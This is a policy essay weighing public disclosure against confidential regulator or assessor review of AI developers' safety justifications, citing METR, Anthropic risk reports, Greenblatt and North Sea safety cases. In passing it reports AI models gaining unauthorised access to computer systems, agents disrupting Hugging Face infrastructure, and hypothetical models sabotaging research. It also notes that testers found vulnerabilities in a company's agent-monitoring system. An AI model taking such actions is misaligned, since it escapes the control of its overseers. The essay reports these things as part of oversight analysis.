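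The California report replies that public disclosure is much more likely to lead to accountability, because governments, the media, civil society and researchers can all act on it. It adds that governments should plan in advance how they will analyse the information and base decisions on it. This second point largely concedes the objection, since a government without a plan could collect excellent disclosures and not act on them.

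The strength of the objection therefore depends on the rest of the law. It is weak against Malgieri and Pasquale's proposal, which would let an authority refuse a licence. It is also fairly weak for hiring tools, because an applicant who learns of a gap between age groups may be able to bring a discrimination claim. For a frontier model that breaks no existing law, publication might do no more than embarrass the company. It could still persuade legislators that they need stronger powers, but only after the release.

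### Finding mistakes that insiders miss

Kokotajlo makes the boldest version of the error-finding argument in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He expects that a company which built AI as capable as the best human experts would keep it secret for months. A few dozen people would check whether it was safe, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which of their worries to take seriously. He compares this to the Manhattan Project, where some physicists feared that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere and did calculations to rule it out. He expects equally grave arguments about AI, but thinks they will rely less on calculation and more on speculation.

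Kokotajlo proposes that companies publish a safety case, keep it up to date, invite public comment and let employees criticise it online without needing approval. He thinks this would bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the problem. That figure is a guess, and it assumes a larger package that also gives at least 10,000 outside researchers access to the company's internal models. Publishing the safety case alone would presumably achieve less.

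Outsiders can find some faults in a developer's testing from a written description, without access to the model. OpenAI published the tests it had used to judge whether its model o1-preview could help people make biological weapons. Transformer quotes an independent analyst who studied these multiple-choice tests and could not tell whether the model met OpenAI's definition of high risk. The analyst doubted that OpenAI could tell either. Transformer also says outside experts "might have spotted" a mistake that OpenAI's testing missed, an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. This example is weaker because nobody can know whether they would have spotted it.

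Computer security has a longer record. Programmers have a saying that with enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow, and many companies now pay strangers to report flaws. Hall and colleagues describe how companies such as AOL and Netflix released user data they believed was anonymous. Researchers then identified some of the users, and organisations became more reluctant to publish such data. The companies had made an honest mistake about a technical question that outsiders understood better.

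However, publication helps only if someone examines what is published. The longer version of *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* (2025) cites security expert Bruce Schneier's caveat that open code is safer only if people study it and developers fix the bugs promptly. Justifications for frontier models do attract expert readers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has published separate reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. A small vendor's justification for its CV-screening product might go unread until someone complained about the product, but the document would at least be available by then.

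Supporters of publication can argue that no regulator could hire everyone worth hearing. The California report estimates that thousands of people are willing to evaluate models, with a wider range of backgrounds than the companies' own staff. However, a regulator that hired good experts could give them access that a published document would not. In October 2026 METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. They needed access to the system to do this.

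Kokotajlo admits that openness would also inform bad actors sooner. He replies that foreign governments will find out by spying anyway, just as Stalin's spies told him more about the Manhattan Project than Congress knew. That may be right about China, but it doesn't cover criminals or terrorists, who have no comparable spies. Kokotajlo would deny them access to the models themselves and accepts the remaining risk.

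### Learning from rivals' safety work

Much of the debate about frontier AI in 2026 has been about letting outside groups verify companies' safety claims. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR argues that this is premature. She focuses on the danger that people lose control of AI systems, and argues that companies' claims about it are too general to prove or disprove and that there are no settled methods for measuring it. She thinks companies and outside investigators should first produce much more concrete evidence and publish as much of it as they can, which she calls evidence transparency.

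One reason to require publication is that AI companies learn from each other mainly in public. Before the industry can agree on safety standards, each company has to understand its rivals' methods well enough to try them on its own models. Sharing these details privately with a competitor is socially and legally difficult, and Cotra says that attempts to do so have struggled. Researchers therefore read other companies' papers, system cards and risk reports to learn how those companies train and monitor their models. Cotra has often heard this from researchers, though she adds that the documents usually lack the practical detail that would make them most useful.

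Publication would also let outside scientists join the discussion. A catastrophe would harm them as much as anyone, but they stand to gain much less than company employees from moving fast. Cotra expects standards written with their help to strike a very different balance between safety and speed.

Her third reason is that publication lets others judge the evaluators. If an evaluator examines a company and reports only a verdict, nobody else can tell whether it did a good job, and companies can choose lenient evaluators. An evaluator that publishes its evidence and methods has to convince other scientists. Cotra's example is METR's investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR published an appendix on its methodology but not its prompts or code. Cotra believes a careful reader can interpret the findings about as well as she can. She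 is judging her own organisation's work, but other people can at least check it.

Required publication would let rivals learn from a company's investment without paying for it. A developer that has to publish an expensive new way to monitor its models may spend less next time. Cotra allows for redactions to protect intellectual property. Her broader answer would be that a safety method does little good if only one company uses it, because standards have to apply across the whole industry to reduce the risk durably.

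Cotra's argument supports a publication duty only indirectly. She calls for more published evidence but does not argue in the post for a law requiring it. She also wants open-ended investigations, which she contrasts with attempts to prove or disprove a structured safety case. If a law led companies to publish polished arguments with little evidence behind them, their rivals would learn almost nothing.

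### Files that only officials and the company read

If only a developer and its regulator can read the developer's justification, nobody else can tell whether the regulator was too lenient. The regulator may have too few staff, or may come to see the industry's success as part of its job, which is known as regulatory capture. Steinzor (2011), in *Lessons from the North Sea*, makes this argument about British offshore oil rigs. Each operator has to write a safety case, which only the company, the regulator and, in limited circumstances, a workers' representative may read in full.

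Britain adopted this system after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988 and killed 167 people. Officials had inspected the platform weeks earlier. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, found the inspections "superficial to the point of being of little use" as a test of safety. The inspectors came from the Department of Energy, which also promoted the industry. The government later gave their job to the Health and Safety Executive.

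After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, some experts wanted the United States to copy Britain's safety case system. Steinzor objected that American regulators had about 55 inspectors for 3,500 offshore facilities and could not review so many long documents properly. She wanted compliance documents to be open to public interest groups, insurers and investors, who could do some of the checking. The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group that Steinzor led, added in *Deepwater Horizon Spill Commission Waivers on Self Regulation* that overworked British officials examined a safety case when a facility opened and might give notice before inspecting the facility.

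The main objection is that the British system seems to work. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. looks to British model to improve offshore drilling safety* (2010) reported that the North Sea's safety record suggested the system had major advantages. In OE Digital's *Safety case may be in store for US*, William Reilly, who co-chaired the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon spill, said that the fatality rate in the Gulf of Mexico was five times that in the North Sea, even though the North Sea is harsher.

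This comparison does not settle whether the files should be secret, because the two countries regulated drilling differently in many other ways. Steinzor cites the inspections that Cullen condemned, but they took place before Britain required these safety cases. They show that officials can be lenient or overstretched, but not that confidential safety cases make them so. Steinzor also cites a 2005 review that revealed serious gaps in the new system, but the Health and Safety Executive carried out that review itself, so it is poor evidence that the regulator was protecting the industry. The capture argument is plausible, but there is little evidence for it from the North Sea. Drug and pesticide files are a better test because outsiders have been able to read some of them.

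### Whether secrecy protects safeguards

Developers often say that describing their safeguards would help people defeat them. Security researchers have long heard the same argument about other systems. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote on military codes, argued that a code should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Hall and colleagues call the opposite approach security by obscurity. They admit that hiding a system's design makes an attack somewhat harder. But a company that relies on secrecy may leave a flaw in place because it assumes nobody will find it, and secrecy keeps away the people who would have reported the flaw.

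Suppose a developer says it can't describe, even in general terms, how it stops a model from helping someone make a biological weapon. If a general description is enough to defeat the safeguard, the safeguard is weak, and the public has good reason to want to know that before the model's release.

AI does not fit the comparison perfectly. The owner of a published code can change its secret key if someone steals it, but an AI developer may know of a way around its safeguards that it cannot quickly close. Hall and colleagues also point out that a model's behaviour depends on its training data, which may be private, and that publishing the measures a system optimises can make them easier to game. If the CV vendor published its exact scoring formula, applicants could fill their CVs with whatever earned points.

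Security researchers disclose dangerous details in stages. They tell the developer about a flaw first and publish it later, so that there is time to fix it. The California report recommends something similar for AI, with general information about risks made public and specific vulnerabilities disclosed first to those who can fix them. The security argument therefore answers one common reason for withholding a whole justification statement, that it may contain dangerous details, but it does not support publishing flaws that nobody has fixed yet.

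### Writing for critics or for lawyers

Supporters also hope that the prospect of publication will improve the document itself. An engineer who knows that hostile experts will study a test may design it more carefully, and an executive may hesitate to sign a weak argument. Others predict that the company's lawyers will rewrite everything. If critics, plaintiffs and prosecutors can all use a published claim against the company, the safest claim is a vague one. The accountability that supporters want would make this worse, because a company has more reason to say little when its statements are easier to hold against it.

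The California report argues that a company with good, independently verified safety practices could reduce its exposure to lawsuits by publishing them. That gives careful companies a reason to be specific, but it also encourages careless ones to be vague. Cotra finds companies' current claims too imprecise to check, although she doesn't blame lawyers for this. Redwood Research fears that publishing only safety cases would distort how companies reason about risk.

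Companies can also get some of this discipline without publication. John Crum, an oil executive who had worked under the British system, told the Los Angeles Times that an operator has no excuse when things go wrong, because "you're the one who wrote the plan". Hardly anyone outside the company and the regulator could read that plan, but writing it and being responsible for it still seem to have mattered to him. Environmental disclosure laws provide better evidence on whether a public audience changes what companies do.

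A well-drafted law could limit the lawyers' influence over some parts of the document. If it requires the vendor to report the error rate for applicants over 50 and how it measured that rate, the vendor has little room to be vague. The law can't set similar requirements for the vendor's doubts about its own test, because nobody can specify in advance what would worry an honest author. Publication is therefore likely to improve the measurements more than it makes the argument around them more candid.

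### When a summary is enough

Disclosure laws often require too little detail to serve their purpose. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls this the specification gap. For example, a California law, AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI to state whether their training data include personal information. This statement doesn't tell a person whether a developer used her data, because she would need some way to search the data to find out. The paper adds that outsiders can rarely check such a statement by examining the finished model.

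In an extreme example, American cigarette companies had to print a single line on packets from 1966, warning that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". According to the California report, the companies had lobbied for that line in place of a stronger warning, and the line revealed nothing about the evidence they held.

A summary can be enough for accountability if it contains the right information. The 57-year-old applicant needs the error rates for her age group, a short account of the test and the vendor's reason for accepting the gap. She doesn't need the names of the 40 employers or the technical design. It is also easier to hold a company to a short, definite claim than to a hundred pages of qualifications. The security argument likewise requires only a general description of the safeguards and how the developer tested them.

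Scientists looking for errors and rivals who want to copy a safety technique need a lot of detail, including the full methods and results. Even a long document can be useless to them if the developer removes the passages they need. The *AI 2040 transparency plan*, part of a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, compares several levels of openness about AI research. It says that public discussion of safety cases would be very well informed if everyone could see all the research. For filtered access, it says only that the quality of discussion "depends on redactions".

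Publishing only a summary does the least to address the concern about regulatory capture. To judge whether an official was too lenient, outsiders need the evidence the official relied on and the official's reasons for accepting it. A summary written by the company and approved by the same official could leave out the results that a stricter reader would question.

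## The case for showing it only to regulators and vetted assessors

Supporters of confidential review may want as much scrutiny as supporters of publication do. Their best argument is that a developer can show regulators and vetted assessors far more than it could safely publish, and that these readers can ask questions, run tests and insist on answers. Before publishing a justification, the developer will remove whatever might help a competitor or a criminal, so supporters think a few qualified people reading the full version would do more good than the public reading an edited one.

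The reviewers could be officials or private assessors. Officials often have legal powers to demand documents. A private assessor such as METR sees only what the developer agrees to show it, and the developer can end the arrangement.

### What companies promised in Seoul

At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary promises about assessing and managing the risks of their most advanced models. The companies also promised to tell the public how they keep these commitments. They can hold something back if publishing it would increase risk or expose commercially sensitive material "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Even then, they are supposed to show what they withheld to "trusted actors", among them their home governments, "as appropriate".

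The exception does not cover every trade secret. To withhold a training method, a company has to judge that the harm from publishing it would outweigh the benefit to society, and a rival's interest in it is not enough. But the company makes that judgment itself, and the words "as appropriate" also give it some discretion over what it shows the government.

Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, applies the clause to eight kinds of information that a company has before it trains a frontier model. That is earlier than a justification statement, but the problem of deciding who should read what is the same. Four of the eight show how the answers differ:

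- Cybersecurity. The company could tell the public whether it considers its protection adequate, and tell the government which measures it uses.
- Outside testing. The company could publish who will test the model, with what resources and for how many weeks. Companies later put much of this in system cards, so it is hardly secret.
- Training data. A description can reveal whether the model will learn from biological sequences, which matters for weapons risk. Companies call their data commercially sensitive, though openness could also expose them to copyright lawsuits.
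- Location of the computing cluster. Attackers might use this, but anyone with satellite images can probably find a site that consumes a gigawatt of power.

The length of the training run, the computing power and the amount of data should roughly match the capability that the company predicts. A government with all four figures could check this and ask about any mismatch, but a member of the public who saw only the prediction could not.

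For most of the list, including computing power and training data, Belfield concludes only that the costs and benefits "must be weighed against one another", which leaves the hardest decisions open. The case for restriction is clearest for details that would expose a security weakness, and even there Belfield would have the company publish its conclusion. The paper therefore supports dividing a justification into public and private parts more than keeping the whole document private.

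### Methods that rivals could copy

The more rivals could learn from a published statement, the more copying would discourage companies from developing new methods. In the CV vendor's test, two recruiters each graded 5,000 applications, which took about 1,670 hours in total at ten minutes per application. A competitor who read about the test would learn that two people should grade separately, which it could have guessed. It would still have to pay for its own grading, because the vendor would not publish the grades.

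A frontier developer has more to fear, because a paragraph about a training technique might save a rival months of work. Anthropic gave this kind of reason for removing evidence from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Someone who worries about a race to build dangerous AI may want such details kept private even if they don't care about Anthropic's profits. But a company that only wanted to stay ahead could give the same reason, and outsiders would struggle to tell which motive it had.

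In a Tech Brew interview (2025) about AI companies' poor documentation, the commentator Robusto said that anything these companies disclose, however little, "can be picked up by their competitors". This applies most to voluntary disclosure, where a company that publishes alone gets nothing in return. If the law required publication, the company could also read its rivals' statements. The exchange would still be uneven, because the leading company has the most to lose and a foreign company outside the law could read the statements without publishing its own. The best evidence on how much firms copy comes from shale gas, where drillers had to disclose the chemicals they used.

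The argument is strong for withholding training methods but weak for withholding error rates and test results. It is weakest for safety methods, because the public gains when rivals copy them, even if the company that paid to develop them does not.

### Details that help attackers

A full justification for a frontier model might describe which requests got past its safeguards, or which steps in making a biological weapon the model explains best. Those details should not be published. The argument for secrecy is strongest for them, but they make up a small part of the file. A developer could report how often its safeguards failed without listing the prompts that got past them. The argument applies to almost none of the CV vendor's file, where the worst likely misuse is an applicant gaming the ranking.

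Confidential review also has security risks, because every assessor who holds a copy is another target. METR (2026) disclosed two incidents from earlier that year. In March, attackers stole a key that gave them paid access to public models and ran up charges. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through an access point that METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security.

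The March theft looks like ordinary crime, and neither incident proves that anyone was after a developer's secrets. Assessors can also take precautions. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by codename. A regulator that received files from every developer would be a more attractive target than METR and need at least as much protection.

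### Whether authors are franker in private

An engineer who doubts a test may be readier to write that down for a regulator bound by confidentiality than for critics and plaintiffs.

Anthropic wrote a public and a private version of its August 2026 risk report, which allows a rare comparison. The public version said that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

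The difference affected how a reader would judge the report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

This is some evidence that companies are franker in private, though it is only one report, and Anthropic may have shortened the passage without meaning to sound more certain. It is a poor argument for keeping the franker version secret, because the public received a more confident claim than the company held, and publishing the omitted doubt would not have revealed a training method. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's posts and evidently allowed the 1.97 figure to be published. A law could require the public version to express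 the same degree of certainty as the private one.

How frank a developer is also depends on whether the reader can stop the release. A developer that needs a licence wants to persuade the licensing authority, so it has a reason to play down its doubts even in a confidential file. It has the least to lose from being open with an assessor who cannot stop the release, but that assessor can also do the least about any problems the file describes.

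### Readers who can ask for more

Few members of the public could understand the records behind a justification, such as thousands of test transcripts. A regulator with the right staff could, and it could also ask the developer follow-up questions and demand results that the developer had not thought to include.

METR's work shows what a skilled reader can add. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied partly on a survey about how people used its models. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research, with access to non-public evidence, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The survey had a problematic sample and questions that were too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get. A good statistician could have found several of these faults from a published description of the survey, so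 part of the review did not need confidential access.

A developer can publish one version of its justification and still have to answer a regulator's further questions in private. Supporters of confidentiality can respond that companies would resist handing over each extra document if a freedom-of-information request might later make it public. That is a reason to keep the extra documents confidential, but not the justification itself.

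A second reply is that regulators may lack the expertise or power this argument assumes they have. Tech Policy Press points out that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that evaluates AI systems, relies on voluntary agreements with developers. The outlet also warns that enforcement will be weak if the only people able to audit AI systems work for the companies. Developers can refuse a voluntary review. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute.

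The argument from expertise is therefore much stronger if the law gives expert readers a right to see the file. A proposal in the Massachusetts Senate would go partway by requiring large developers to hire independent evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that the proposal has divided the industry.

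### Evaluators inside the companies

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began using confidential review without waiting for a law. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything, because some information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore gives outside evaluators deep access and has them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions.

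In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), citing two people familiar with the negotiations, reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators working in their offices might take secrets to rivals. Ideas under discussion included having company staff watch the evaluators and barring anyone from working inside two companies at once.

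In the talks, both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October, but Anthropic seemed to have softened its position towards some evaluators by 8 October (Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*). A week later Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR. Six METR employees have company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*).

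OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, the safety lab Apollo Research, the interpretability company Goodfire, and Transluce, which studies the behaviour of AI systems. METR now works with both developers, so any ban on working for two at once can apply only to individual staff.

| Arrangement | Who publishes | What the developer can do |
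|---|---|---|
| Anthropic with METR | METR | Require redactions, but not veto the report |
| Anthropic with new evaluators | The evaluator | Review and sign off reports while the evaluator learns how its models work |
| OpenAI with its four assessors | Each assessor | Redact confidential information and request a delay |

Boero (2026) emphasises in the French news report *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't block METR's conclusions. That matters, but a developer may still be able to remove the evidence for a conclusion it can't block.

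On 5 November METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions freely, disclose that Anthropic had made cuts, and list which important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly how much is missing.

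Outside readers still have to take METR's word for what the redacted evidence means. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together. Other scientists might have read it differently. A trusted reader's verdict can substitute for publication fairly well when the evidence is clear, but the verdict on ambiguous evidence may depend on who the reader is.

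### Who chooses the assessor

Critics doubt that METR is the right reader. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not a meaningful check. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. He adds that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place in banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor.

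METR's published findings count against the first charge. METR said that one Anthropic report did not support its own conclusion, and that one of the company's thresholds may have been crossed earlier than Anthropic said. Neither finding threatened a release, though, and METR agreed that the risk from the July models was low. Nobody has yet seen what happens when an assessor concludes that a company should withdraw its most profitable model.

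Developers can also influence a report without deleting its conclusions. A Russian-language summary of the Reuters story, *Контроль публикаций отчетов о рисках ИИ OpenAI и Anthropic*, says that OpenAI removed non-public information from a report on how autonomous AI agents had disrupted Hugging Face's infrastructure, and changed the report's structure, tone and emphasis. The researchers said that their main conclusions had not changed. OpenAI told Reuters that it does not seek to approve whole reports and that evaluators can disclose large cuts. But a change of emphasis can affect what readers remember, and they would not learn of it from a note about deleted passages.

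More than 200 researchers have signed an open letter asking for fully independent reviews, broad access to models and protection for evaluators against retaliation. A law could provide these by having an authority choose and pay the assessors. It could also have someone other than the developer check the redactions. METR has tried a weaker version of this. It read the unredacted text of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, then assessed the scope of the redactions and whether it agreed with the company's stated reasons for them (METR, 2026).

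### The White House's unpublished rules

The US government has kept a different kind of document secret, its framework for reviewing certain powerful AI models for security risks before their release. Officials finished the framework on 1 August 2026 under an order on advanced AI and security that President Trump signed in June. Companies take part voluntarily.

Days later officials told a handful of technology companies that they would not publish it, Semafor reported. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation, names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the companies that would know the details. Companies that weren't briefed might decide against a review because they don't know what it involves.

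This drew criticism from people who otherwise disagree about regulation. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the framework a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime", as Nolan (2026) reports in Fortune. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill to put a civilian agency in charge of frontier AI, said that oversight belongs "where it can be seen and questioned".

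In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led a group of more than 25 organisations from the left and right in asking the White House to publish the framework. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) first reported their letter. The group complained that secrecy entrenches the largest companies, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). Officials had mostly left smaller and open-source developers out of the preview, so those developers had to prepare for a review without having read its rules.

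Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, requested the records under freedom-of-information law and sued to obtain them. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the government promptly released 132 pages but blacked out nearly everything. The group's lead counsel, Deana El-Mallawany, said that criteria known only to a few powerful people were "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse". The group was still pursuing the case in mid-September.

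### Secret files and secret criteria

The arguments for keeping a developer's file confidential mostly don't apply to officials' own criteria. The criteria contain no company's training methods, so publishing them would not let rivals copy anyone's work. Keeping them secret hurts competition, because the largest developers know the rules and their smaller rivals don't. Confidentiality may help engineers record their private doubts frankly, but that is a weak reason to withhold rules that companies have to follow.

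Suppose an authority refused to license the CV vendor's product because the gap between older and younger applicants, 16% against 10%, was too large. It could keep the vendor's technical design confidential and still publish the largest gap it accepts. Other vendors could then fix their systems before applying, and outsiders could criticise the limit or ask why a competitor with a similar gap had received a licence. Publishing the limit would also partly answer the worry about regulatory capture, which is hardest to answer when the public can see neither the evidence nor the standard.

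Officials have a good reason to hide some details of their tests. A developer that knew the exact questions could train its model to pass them, and a list of the most worrying answers might help someone build a weapon. But officials could withhold the questions and still publish the dangers they test for, the results that would concern them and how they would respond to those results.

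## The case for publishing a shorter or different document

A developer could publish its whole justification and still mislead readers, because people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for reasons to think so. Ryan Greenblatt makes this objection in Redwood Research's proposal that developers publish risk reports instead. Others would have developers publish the argument for safety, but at a different time or in versions of different lengths.

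### Evidence instead of an argument

Greenblatt is concerned with catastrophic risks from frontier models, and he doesn't expect companies to write serious safety cases about the ones that worry him most. He thinks a company that couldn't write a good safety case would very likely carry on anyway. Its researchers would then be under pressure to make the company look as good as possible, and its employees would have less reason to look for signs of danger.

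Greenblatt wants the company to collect the evidence for and against danger instead. The report would cover security failures, misbehaviour by the company's models, and mistakes that could do more harm later if nobody corrected them. It would also include interviews with employees about the risks and what future models may be able to do. Informed people disagree considerably about these risks, so he thinks it is more useful to give readers the evidence than to focus on the company's case for safety.

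The company would still redact the public version, under a published redaction policy. The policy would allow it to remove very dangerous information and important intellectual property that has little to do with risk. If a redaction hid something readers needed to judge the risk, the company would have to flag it clearly.

Outside experts with no financial ties to the company would check the redactions against the policy. They would also comment on whether each redaction was reasonable, since a company could faithfully follow a bad policy. They could request more information, and the company could answer their concerns before publication. Greenblatt would ideally have outsiders write the report too, working inside the company with the same access as an employee.

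He is not sure that outsiders would do better than the staff of the more safety-minded companies. But the public can see when a company turns away a particular reviewer, while it may never find out who is on an internal team. He also admits that staff might stop sharing bad news with colleagues if an outsider in the office could put it in a public report.

### What Anthropic's risk reports revealed

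Anthropic's August 2026 report contained the kind of evidence Greenblatt wants. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop models from helping with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on the models. About 50,000 people had access. Anthropic searched the conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse, but concluded that other similar problems were now more likely to exist. It also corrected its February report's risk rating from "very low" to "low".

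A justification written before release would probably have described the filters as working, because Anthropic had not thought of those platforms as a source of risk. Anthropic also missed the gap when it wrote the February risk report, so the format did not help it find the problem. But the format did give Anthropic an obvious place to disclose the problem and correct the earlier rating, which a document written once, before release, would not have done.

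In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi writes that he was wrong to be sceptical of these reports at first, because Anthropic revealed a lot of new information that it did not have to disclose, some of it alarming. His approval assumes that the company is not leaving out the most alarming information, and outsiders can't check that. GovAI also values the reports but notes that they still rely largely on what the company chooses to say about itself.

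One reader of Greenblatt's post doubted that calling a document a risk report would lead companies to write more about extreme dangers. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) partly supports that doubt. Its section on sabotage by AI systems is organised as numbered claims, much like a safety case. METR reviewed the section on automated research and found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a "no". The section also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but partly because of evidence that appeared after the model's release. A company can evidently write a one-sided argument under either title, so a law would have to specify the contents and provide for outside review.

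### The burden of proof

Greenblatt gives the best objection to his own proposal, which is that evidence about these risks will probably be sparse and companies can avoid looking for evidence that would embarrass them. If the law requires only evidence of risk, a company that finds little will seem free to go ahead, whereas the same lack of evidence would be a reason to stop if the law required a convincing argument that the model is safe.

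He agrees that developers should carry the burden of proof. He would have them announce when they can no longer argue convincingly for a high degree of safety, and perhaps include a safety case in the risk report for reviewers to criticise. But he doubts that a poor safety case would alarm anyone enough to prompt strong action.

That doubt is reasonable while nobody has the power to stop a release. Under the licensing regime that Malgieri and Pasquale propose, a poor case would keep the product off the market. Anthropic makes a similar distinction in its scaling policy. It commits to publishing risk reports, but for the industry it recommends that third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough. Safety cases therefore make more sense where someone can reject them, and risk reports where the main aim is to inform people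 without that power.

Greenblatt's objection is also weaker for ordinary commercial systems. The CV vendor can measure how its product treats older applicants and compare the result with discrimination law. It may still choose a flattering test, but it is not trying to prove that something unprecedented won't happen.

### Reports that don't wait for a release

Companies are often in a hurry to launch new models. If a document can hold up a launch, managers will press staff to finish it quickly, and its quality will suffer. Companies could instead publish reports at regular intervals, with extra ones when a model becomes much more capable.

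Anthropic has provided a little evidence that tight deadlines make testing worse. In 2024 it finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline and said the delay had made the tests better. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation" (elicitation means getting a model to show everything it can do). This is a company's explanation of its own missed deadline, and the deadline had nothing to do with a release. Regular reports can evidently be rushed too if the interval is short, though missing a deadline would not delay a product release.

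Anthropic now publishes its risk reports on a schedule, whether or not it has released a model. Its policy requires an extra analysis when it publicly deploys a significantly more capable model. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that a model used internally poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. Greenblatt is sympathetic to using a capability threshold in law. For example, the full requirements could start once AI speeds up progress in AI methods by about half. Judging by Anthropic's August estimates, at least one company has probably passed that point.

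Regular reports can also cover models that are never released. The August report described an unreleased model, Model 2, that was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models. Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions it trains and tests without intending to release them (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). A duty that applied only at release would not have covered it.

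### Danger before release

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025, argues that an AI model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company. Thieves could steal it, employees could misuse it, or the model could pursue goals nobody intended, for example by sabotaging further research. Testing a car or a toy just before it goes on sale makes sense because most of the danger is to the customer, but testing an AI model just before release comes too late to prevent these harms. METR therefore wants companies to test for dangerous capabilities before they use a model widely themselves, and to disclose how they decide whether to build more powerful ones. It still considers testing before release necessary.

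Events in 2026 support METR's point. In July Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The earliest happened in April and nobody noticed for about three months, according to a letter to the company from the office of Congressman Casar. Anthropic began checking its test records two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. A quarterly report published in June would also have missed the April incident, because Anthropic did not yet know about it.

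METR's argument is therefore as much a problem for regular reports as for reports at release. A model can be in internal use for months before the next report is due, and the company will write an extra report only if it notices that one is needed. Anthropic began using Claude Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026 and published its discussion of the model's risks six weeks later, on 7 April. Anthropic acknowledged that it had not known how risky the model was when internal use began.

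The blog post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that the company probably broke its own policy, because some outside partners had the model weeks before 7 April. Anthropic might answer that this limited access was not a public deployment, a term the policy did not define. It is less clear whether the company also missed the 30-day deadline for internal use. The 30 days start when the company determines that a model poses significantly greater risks, and neither that policy nor the version in force since July 2026 sets a deadline for that decision. A law could fix this by requiring the decision before internal use begins.

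Later reports also remove a check before the product reaches the market. If the CV vendor's first report were due six months after launch, employers could have ranked thousands of applicants before anyone outside the company saw the error rates. The 57-year-old might have lost her chance at the job by then. The vendor's product does little harm until employers use it, so the right time to report on a hiring tool is before it is sold.

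Relying on the last regular report for a frontier model means using an older model as evidence about a newer one. That is sensible only if successive models differ little and the safeguards have some margin. When progress is fast, the reports have to come more often. It would be better to require developers to publish a short statement of test results and safeguards before each release, and a periodic full risk report that also covers internal models. Staff would have less to write in the weeks before a launch, and the public would still get the main figures in time.

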